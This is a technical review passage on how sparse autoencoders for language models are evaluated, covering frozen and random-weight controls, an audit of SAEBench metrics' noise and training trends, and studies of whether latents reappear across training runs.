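Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the SAE's training. They worked mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 latents, and compared ordinary SAEs with three versions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder, which decides when each latent fires, can learn.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights. The SAE can learn each latent's direction and firing threshold, but not what kind of input makes it fire.
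- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions and can adjust them, but each one must keep an overlap (cosine similarity) of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its directions were still close to their random starting points.

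The frozen versions scored close to a fully trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But no single frozen version achieved all three scores. The results are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
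|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Only the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on RAVEL. In a separate series of single runs at an L0 of 160 or more, the fully frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62, while the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, so random directions gave roughly a third to a half of the trained SAE's improvement over that baseline.

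### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

An overlap of 0.8 sounds like a tight constraint, but it leaves a direction a lot of freedom. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The latent can move to

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

The length of v is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and its overlap with r is 0.8, so the constraint allows it. Its overlap with u is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, with any given direction. The soft-frozen latent can therefore overlap with a feature about 29 times as much as a random direction typically would.

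Several such latents together can do better still. Suppose ten latents all lean towards u in this way, and their random starting directions are perpendicular to each other as well as to u. If an edit raises all ten by 1, the activation moves by

6u + 0.8 × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀)

The random parts point in different directions, so their total length is only 0.8 × √10, or about 2.5. The whole move therefore has an overlap of 6 / √(36 + 6.4) = 0.92 with u. RAVEL's trained mask can pick such a group.

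Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a particular feature has less than one chance in 10³¹⁵ of having an overlap of at least 0.8 with any of the random starting directions. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation does show that the SAE's latents are extremely unlikely to match a given feature exactly, but "nearly fixed" understates how much they can learn. The experiment usefully shows that an SAE can succeed on RAVEL without exact directions, but it doesn't show that an SAE can succeed without learned ones.

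Tighter constraints give some idea of how much learning is enough. When the required overlap with the starting direction rose to 0.95, a direction could still reach an overlap of √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31 with u. The RAVEL score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

### How close the frozen versions really came

The tests on other layers and models add little evidence against RAVEL. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen versions between 0.49 and 0.51. At layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored about 0.53 and the frozen versions between 0.48 and 0.52. The scores are close because even the trained SAEs scored barely higher than making no intervention would.

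The trained SAEs also won more often than the word "match" suggests. Across all layers, models and designs in these tables, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With three runs per setting, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in the remaining comparisons.

The autointerp result is harder to dismiss. Half the passages in Korznikov and colleagues' test activated the latent, so a judge that always gave the same answer would have scored 0.5, while the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The test used only 200 latents per SAE and one training run, but the 0.03 gap between the two scores is small compared with how far both are above chance.

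Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three frozen versions and report the gap on each metric. That is a sensible minimum, though beating the fully frozen decoder is quite different from beating the soft-frozen one.

### A shuffled decoder and a random autoencoder

Chanin broke SAEs more thoroughly. He started from the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one control, he shuffled the decoder, so each latent still fired on the same inputs but had another latent's direction. A latent for dogs might now add the direction for legal documents. In the other, he used an SAE with random weights throughout and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the original, about 125.

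The table shows averages over three runs on a reduced version of the benchmark, so the original SAE's scores differ somewhat from its scores on the full version. Probing uses five latents, and TPP and SCR delete ten.

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, *SAEBench* tasks | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113-task version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
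| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder left probing and autointerp unchanged because both depend only on which latents fire and how strongly, which the encoder alone determines. The other *SAEBench* metrics all use the decoder. Loss recovered, RAVEL and unlearning put the decoder's output back into the language model, while absorption, SCR and TPP use the latents' decoder directions to work out how much each latent contributes to a classifier.

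A latent's autointerp score would be the same if the latent's direction had nothing to do with the concept in its description. A clear description and a high score are therefore not enough reason to expect that raising the latent will steer the model towards that concept.

The random SAE scored lower than the original on every metric, but its probing score of about 0.74 could be mistaken for that of a weak but working SAE. Guessing would get about 0.5 on balanced tasks. The random SAE does better than guessing partly because probing uses labels to choose the best latents from a very large number. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to the direction that separates two classes would typically have an overlap of about 0.08 with it, four times that of an ordinary random direction. A classifier can then combine the five best. The original SAE's probing score is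 about 0.36 above chance, but only about 0.11 above what selecting from random latents provides.

Autointerp has a similar floor, because a judge that always answers "no" scores about 0.71. The random SAE's 0.694 is therefore what we would expect from useless descriptions. The original SAE scores only about 0.1 higher.

Chanin counts TPP among the metrics that detect both broken SAEs, but the evidence is weak because even the original SAE scored close to zero (0.046, with a standard deviation of 0.029 between runs). SCR separated the original from both controls much more clearly.

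### What each metric can rule out

RAVEL detects severe damage to an SAE but misses mild damage, which is why it seems to fail as a test in Korznikov and colleagues' study and to pass in Chanin's. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the shuffled and random SAEs scored 0.29, the frozen decoder about 0.55, the frozen encoder 0.64, and trained SAEs about 0.70 to 0.72. The soft-frozen decoder, whose directions had learned a good deal, scored 0.73.

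A score of 0.29 is far below the score for making no edit, so the edit made the model get questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. The low score mainly reflects failed reconstruction, because a useless decoder replaces the city's activation with something close to noise.

The frozen versions give some evidence that RAVEL measures more than reconstruction. The SAE with a frozen encoder explained less variance than the one with a frozen decoder (0.48 compared with 0.57) but scored higher on RAVEL (0.64 compared with 0.55). Its decoder was still trained, so it could learn directions, which matter for editing. The SAE with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder did better on probing, which depends only on when latents fire. JumpReLU SAEs showed the same pattern on both RAVEL and probing.

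The autointerp results are also consistent with each other. A random SAE on a trained language model gets a low score, while a trained SAE on a random language model can get a high one. A high score can therefore show that the SAE was trained on its inputs, but not that those inputs contain anything the language model learned.

| Metric | What a good score rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
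| Variance explained | fully random directions or encoder weights | directions tied to a random start, an untrained language model |
| Autointerp | an SAE with random weights | wrong directions, an untrained language model |
| k-sparse probing | an SAE with random weights, if the score with five latents is well above 0.74 | wrong directions |
| RAVEL | wrong or fully random directions, if the score is well above 0.64 | directions that only partly match features |
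| SCR | wrong directions, an SAE with random weights | directions that only partly match features (untested) |
| TPP | very little when the test deletes only ten latents | an untrained language model |

The thresholds for probing and RAVEL apply to this layer of Gemma-2-2B, and another model would need its own. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE explained about as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE, so an SAE's variance explained has to be compared with that of controls of the same design. Probing and SCR also separated the trained Pythia-1B from the untrained one, but only in a single comparison at one layer. None of these studies tested the controls on feature absorption or unlearning.

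Researchers can also use controls while they design a metric. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs for an image model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Of the metrics it tests, only its own clearly separate the trained SAEs from both controls. The paper's own metrics rely on images with labelled concepts, including artificial images in which the researchers changed a concept. Like probing and RAVEL, they are therefore limited to concepts that someone has already labelled.

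## An audit of SAEBench: noise, training trends and retraining

Controls show whether a metric can distinguish a working SAE from a broken one, but researchers mostly use *SAEBench* to choose between SAEs that all work. A new design may score two or three hundredths higher than an old one on some metric, and later designs then build on the higher-scoring one. In May 2026, Chanin, one of *SAEBench*'s 15 authors, published an audit of whether such small differences are meaningful. The shuffled and random SAEs described above come from the same audit.

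He wants a good metric to have five properties:

- Better SAEs get higher scores wherever the true features are known.
- Scores rise as an SAE trains.
- Testing the same SAE again gives almost the same score.
- Differences between SAEs are much larger than the metric's random fluctuations.
- The ranking of SAEs doesn't depend on arbitrary settings, such as how many latents the test deletes.

No single group of SAEs can show all five, so Chanin ran three tests. He scored one SAE repeatedly, followed other SAEs through training, and scored SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. He covered k-sparse probing, SCR, TPP, autointerp, RAVEL and sae-probes, a version of probing that was added to the suite after publication and uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. He left out unlearning because it needs chat models, and feature absorption because it diagnoses one particular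 fault.

### Testing one autoencoder five times

For the noise test, Chanin ran each metric five times on the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the metrics' random choices changed between runs, such as which latents autointerp samples, so any spread in the scores is noise.

From that spread one can work out how large a difference between two SAEs has to be before it is worth believing. Suppose a metric's scores vary from run to run with standard deviation σ, and a researcher scores two equally good SAEs once each. The difference between the two scores then has variance 2σ², and so a standard deviation of σ√2. If σ were known exactly, a difference larger than 1.96 × √2 × σ would turn up by luck only 5% of the time. But five runs give only a rough estimate of σ, called s, which may well be too low. To allow for this, Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the matching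 value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

| Metric | Average score | s | Smallest reliable difference, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Original probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
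| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| RAVEL, Isolation | 0.736 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

A gain of 0.02 is therefore convincing on RAVEL's Disentangle score but could easily be luck on SCR or on the original probing test with one latent. The small SCR gain that *OrtSAE* reports would be about 0.01 on this SAE, a third of the smallest reliable difference. The Matryoshka SAEs' lead of 30% to 40% on SCR is much less likely to be luck. This SAE scores 0.263 with 20 latents deleted, so a lead of 30% would be about 0.08, and the smallest reliable difference is 0.03. On TPP with ten deletions, the smallest reliable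 difference is larger than the score itself.

The noise followed much the same pattern on three other SAEs, for Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The standard deviations differed by up to a factor of two, so the thresholds are only a rule of thumb for other SAEs. The thresholds also apply to one comparison at a time. A researcher who makes ten independent comparisons between equally good SAEs has a 40% chance of finding at least one "reliable" difference.

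Running the test several times on each SAE lowers the threshold. With S runs each, the formula becomes

smallest reliable difference = t × s × √(2/S)

where t now comes from the t-distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. For three runs, t is again 2.776, and the threshold is 2.27 × s. For five, t is 2.306, and the threshold is 1.46 × s. The audit itself prints about 1.6 × s and 1.0 × s, which don't follow from its own formula and would make researchers too confident. For SCR with ten deletions, five runs of each SAE bring the threshold down to about 0.012, not 0.008.

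Repeated tests of one SAE can't measure how much scores vary between training runs. The five training runs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* give a rough estimate. Their Disentangle scores had a standard deviation of 0.009, nine times the figure for repeated tests of the Gemma Scope SAE. On the 113-dataset probing test with one latent, the standard deviation was 0.004 across training runs and 0.001 across repeated tests. If other designs vary as much, someone who trains each of two designs once needs a gap of about 3.93 × 0.009 = 0.035 on RAVEL to conclude that one is better.

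### Why RAVEL's average is steadier than its parts

Disentangle varied by only 0.001 between tests, while Cause and Isolation varied by 0.019 and 0.018. Disentangle is the average of the other two scores, so if their errors were independent, its standard deviation would be about 0.013. Isolation must therefore fall by nearly as much as Cause rises.

The trained mask is probably the reason. If the mask happens to swap more latents in one run, the edit changes the target attribute more often but also damages other attributes more often. One run might give a Cause of 0.69 and an Isolation of 0.72, and the next 0.66 and 0.75, but Disentangle, the average of the two, would be 0.705 both times. Disentangle is therefore the right score for ranking SAEs. A single run is poor evidence of whether an SAE is better at changing the target or at sparing other attributes, because much of that difference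 depends on how many latents the mask happens to swap.

Huang and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues define Disentangle as the average of Cause and Isolation. An appendix to the audit instead describes Isolation as the score that combines the other two, but the audit's own numbers fit the first definition: (0.676 + 0.736) / 2 = 0.706.

### Probing on 113 datasets

Chanin considers the 113-dataset version of probing the most reliable metric in the suite, partly because random errors on single tasks average out over so many datasets. He also credits the way the classifiers are fitted, with an L1 penalty whose strength is chosen by cross-validation, which makes the result depend less on an arbitrary setting.

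On the original one-latent probing test, a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents scored 0.756 and one with 65,000 scored 0.722. Each score is an average of five runs, so noise can't explain the gap of 0.034. But on the larger set of 113 datasets, both scored 0.763, so either the original tasks or the original way of fitting classifiers must favour the smaller SAE. Repeating the original test would not have revealed this, because every run uses the same datasets and method.

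Even when probing is reliable, it is a narrow metric. The shuffled decoder showed that neither version tests whether a latent has the right direction for editing the model.

### Scores that fall during training

For the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, with about 33,000 latents and either 50 or 100 active per token. He ran the metrics on 28 checkpoints of each. Reconstruction, both versions of probing, autointerp and RAVEL's Disentangle score improved steadily during training.

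SCR and TPP scores often fell as training continued. With 500 latents deleted, TPP fell in all four SAEs, by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion training tokens, and SCR fell too. With only ten deleted, TPP rose in all four, by 0.010 to 0.039 per billion tokens, but SCR still fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion. A researcher using common settings and a common SAE design could therefore find that an SAE scored worse after more training.

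Chanin takes this as a clear sign of a bad metric, and writes that the decline would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. That goes too far, because he measured the trends only after the first 100 million tokens, when the SAEs were already partly trained. In his own control experiment, an SAE with random weights scored far below the trained one on SCR.

The argument also holds only if training makes an SAE better in every respect. Training only improves reconstruction at a given sparsity, and feature absorption shows that an SAE's latents can become worse matches for the model's features while its reconstruction improves. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found something like this on Qwen3-8B, where absorption increased and SCR fell with more training data. Some of the decline in SCR may therefore come from real faults in the SAEs.

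TPP is harder to defend because it rises or falls in the same SAE depending on how many latents the test deletes. Training may concentrate each concept in fewer latents. The ten most relevant latents would then hold more of the concept, so deleting them would give a higher score. With 500 deletions, most of the deleted latents would have little to do with the concept, and the damage to the other classifiers would grow. If so, the SAE has improved, and the score falls because the test deletes too many latents. Even if this explanation is wrong, a fall in TPP with 500 deletions doesn't show that the SAE got worse.

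For each metric, Chanin also compared the differences between the four SAEs' scores with the jumps in a score from one checkpoint to the next. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs were no larger than the jumps.

| Metric | Differences between SAEs relative to jumps between checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Original probing | 2.8 to 4.2 |
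| SCR, up to 20 latents deleted | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 2.6 |
| Autointerp | 1.8 |
| SCR, 50 or more latents deleted | 1.5 |
| RAVEL, Cause and Isolation | 0.7 to 1.0 |

With few deletions, SCR separated these four SAEs better than RAVEL and autointerp did, although Chanin recommends those two metrics and advises against SCR. A high ratio only shows that a metric measures some stable difference between SAEs, which may not be a difference in quality. But this caveat also applies to the 113-dataset probing test.

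### Four nearly identical designs

BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs differ a good deal, but researchers often have to choose between minor variants of one design. Chanin therefore trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries, from one to four, were drawn at random for each training step. He trained each version three times, on 300 million tokens.

He then split each metric's variance into variance between versions, between training runs of the same version, and between checkpoints of the same run. In simulations of pure noise, the between-version share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 actual scores exceeded 20%. Four were simple measures of reconstruction or of how many latents were alive. The other three were probing on 113 datasets with one latent, the same probing with five latents, and RAVEL's Disentangle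 score. With ten deletions, SCR reached 9% and TPP 10%. Chanin treats these two scores as borderline because noise alone exceeded 5% in about a fifth of the simulations but exceeded 10% in only about 2%.

RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful. The simulation treated all 108 scores per metric as independent, but the nine checkpoints from one training run share that run's random variation. For RAVEL, differences between versions accounted for 25% of the variance and random differences between training runs for 26%. With only three runs per version, a result like that would occur about one time in ten even if the four versions were equally good. The RAVEL rankings from different training runs also hardly agreed. Their average rank correlation was 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The evidence for the probing metric is better, with an average correlation of 0.67.

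On nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with ten deletions, a different version came first in each of the three training runs. If each version had been trained only once, the winner on those scores would have been a matter of luck. Chanin acknowledges that nine is no more than chance would produce. The rankings from different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44 on the four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 on the Matryoshka versions. For the Matryoshka versions, the rankings from probing with one latent and with ten were negatively correlated (−0.4).

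It is less clear that the metrics are flawed, because the four versions may be about equally good at everything except reconstruction. If so, a good metric should show no difference between them. Testing whether the metrics miss real differences requires SAEs whose quality is known by other means.

### Comparing scores with the true features

For his third test, Chanin trained 35 such SAEs on the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. The true features are known, so each SAE has an MCC (how well its directions match the features) and an F1 score (how well the firing of its latents matches that of the features). He then built artificial versions of the benchmark tasks. A probing task might be to tell whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. For TPP he used groups of four sibling features in place of professions,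 and for SCR he used pairs of features that occurred together in the classifier's training data.

RAVEL and autointerp could not be included in this test because the artificial data come with no language model to edit and no text to read. These two metrics have therefore passed only the noise and training tests.

The table gives rank correlations over the 35 SAEs. A good metric should correlate strongly with MCC or F1.

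| Metric | Latents used or deleted | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing for single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing did well, particularly for combinations of features, which may be closer to the concepts people ask about. With 16 latents, however, almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing therefore can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones on such tasks. Chanin used ordinary k-sparse probing, so these results support the 113-dataset version only indirectly.

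TPP with ten deletions did not correlate with MCC and correlated negatively with F1. It correlated better (0.42) when the groups consisted of rare features that the SAEs had no room to represent, which is the opposite of what a measure of SAE quality should do.

SCR with ten deletions correlated with true quality about as well as probing for single features did. But Chanin also scored a perfect SAE, whose latents exactly matched the directions and values of the 4,096 most common features. On SCR with ten deletions, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one.

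He doesn't explain why, but the fixed number of deletions is a likely cause. A perfect SAE has one latent for the misleading feature, so the other nine deletions remove something else, possibly including features the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the misleading feature over ten latents loses much less useful information. The same reasoning would explain why the correlation turns negative with 100 or 500 deletions. It also suggests that deleting latents only until the misleading feature is gone could fix SCR.

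Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of the artificial data. The correlation between SCR and MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features fired more often. He considers this gap too large to be chance. However, he tested only five SAEs and one set of tasks per version, and a rank correlation across five SAEs can easily be off by 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between single-feature probing and MCC also fell to 0.00 on one version, which he attributes to an irregular relation between sparsity and MCC there rather than a fault in probing. The comparison on 35 SAEs is much better evidence against SCR.

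### What follows for the suite

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. He recommends reporting reconstruction, both kinds of probing, autointerp and RAVEL's Disentangle score. To improve the suite, he suggests using a larger, more varied set of datasets, fitting the classifiers inside the metrics more carefully, and choosing latents for autointerp reproducibly instead of sampling them at random.

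This advice weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs but doesn't overturn it. They led on five metrics in *SAEBench*, including SCR and TPP. Without those two, they still have a narrow lead on probing, a lead on RAVEL and a large lead on absorption, which Chanin did not audit.

Chanin's conclusion about TPP is well supported, since TPP failed all three tests. The evidence against SCR is strong for 50 or more deletions and weaker for ten. His recommendation of autointerp has less support, because autointerp's low noise and rising scores during training don't show that it measures the right thing, and it scores untrained language models nearly as high as trained ones. Chanin acknowledges that even a metric that passes all his tests could be wrong on real language models, and that the training test used only Gemma-2-2B, with one training run for each of four very different SAEs. None of his 14 co-authors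 on *SAEBench* appears to have published a reply.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

None of these metrics measures whether a second training run would find the same latents. If latents represent features the model really has, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should have most of their latents in common.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so they first paired the latents of two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average overlap between directions. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with an overlap of at least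 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Unshared latents can still be interpretable. One of them fired on definite articles and similar words in formal and legal text, and its description scored 0.91 on a detection test where guessing would score 0.5. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the two directions had an overlap of only 0.27. On average, though, latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

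SAEs agreed less when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active, and more when training was longer. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Comparisons between released SAEs can also mislead. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so similar latents in two of them may partly reflect the shared starting point.

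### A consistency score of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. Their proposed measure, PW-MCC, applies the MCC formula to two learned dictionaries instead of one learned dictionary and the true features. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80.

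The 0.80 is an average overlap between paired latents, so it doesn't mean that 80% of them were shared. The average would also be 0.80 if three-quarters of the pairs had an overlap of 0.95 and the rest 0.35. Still, agreement was clearly better than in the earlier experiment, as 83% of the pairs had an overlap of at least 0.58. This is probably partly because the dictionary was half the size and the SAEs worked on the residual stream, where Pythia's SAEs agree more. Song and colleagues also picked the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is what tuning can achieve, not what an ordinary SAE achieves.

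The average also conceals large differences between common and rare latents:

| Times a latent fires per million tokens | Number of latents | Average overlap with its partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| more than 26,700 | 33 | 0.96 |

So consistency is lowest for rare concepts, which are often the ones a safety researcher would be looking for.

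An SAE can find the true features and still have low consistency. In one artificial test, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 features. Its best 80 latents matched the features with an overlap of 0.95, but PW-MCC was only 0.77 because the spare latents differed between runs. When the SAE had 80 latents for 800 features, which is probably closer to the situation in language models, the overlap was 0.75 and PW-MCC was 0.60.

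High consistency doesn't guarantee correct features either. Feature absorption lowers the training loss, so every run may learn the same merged latent for "short" and "starts with S". Two SAEs would then be perfectly consistent on a latent that matches neither feature. Consistency is best seen as a requirement for true features, not as evidence that an SAE has found them.

A consistency score also needs a baseline, because some directions in a large dictionary will match by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares every score with the score for random dictionaries. After short training runs, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between two decoders was still within 1.5% of the random level.

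### More data, and fewer active latents

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) found a similar gap between reconstruction and reproducibility. It used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to compare SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of latents shared with the reference.

| Model and design | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
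|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

Loss recovered, by contrast, was already within about 0.01 of the reference at 5 million tokens on Gemma. An SAE can therefore be nearly finished by the usual measure when hardly any of its latents have reached their final directions.

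Two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens would not match perfectly either, so lack of data explains only part of the shortfall. The measured overlap could also be too high. In two of the three example pairs in the study, the latents have the same index in both SAEs (2,782 in one pair), which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, two SAEs with different starting weights would probably share even fewer latents.

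The stability of latents across training runs also depends on how many are active per token. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs from three different starting points on a billion tokens, using activations from Pythia-70M. They called a latent stable if each of the other two runs had a latent that overlapped with it by at least 0.7. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of all latents were stable, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. With 256, most latents hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

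RAVEL scores in *SAEBench* were best at an L0 above 400, which suggests that a researcher who tunes an SAE for RAVEL may be making its latents less reproducible. L0 values aren't directly comparable between the two models, because activations have only 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M, compared with 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. But Paulo and Belrose also found that latents became less reproducible as L0 rose in a larger model.

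Lim and colleagues also found that they could predict which latents are stable without training a second SAE. A classifier using six simple statistics from a single run, such as how often and how strongly a latent fires, reached an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated ones to be more stable. Researchers can use these predictions to avoid basing explanations on latents that another run would not contain.

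### The same space, divided differently

Two dictionaries can share no latents and still contain the same information. Suppose one SAE learns the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2, 2, 1)/3, (−2, 1, 2)/3 and (1, −2, 2)/3

These also have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the largest overlap between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7, none of the directions count as shared between the two SAEs.

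In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that much of the disagreement between real SAEs is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in the random seed. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The unstable latents had different individual directions from run to run but spanned much the same region of activation space.

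Unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Deleting them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many to make up for the difference in frequency. Instability is therefore less of a concern for someone who wants to explain most of what a model does than for someone studying a single latent, who has to know whether it is stable.

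*SAEBench* scores are a poor guide to how reproducible an SAE's latents are. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, kept those that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. Its latents were more reproducible than those of an ordinary TopK SAE, but the two scored about the same on *SAEBench*. RAVEL's trained mask shows how this can happen. In the example with three directions, a mask that swaps all three latents would make the same edit with either dictionary if the latents are active. Both SAEs would then get the same Disentangle score, even though no latent in one matches any latent in the other.
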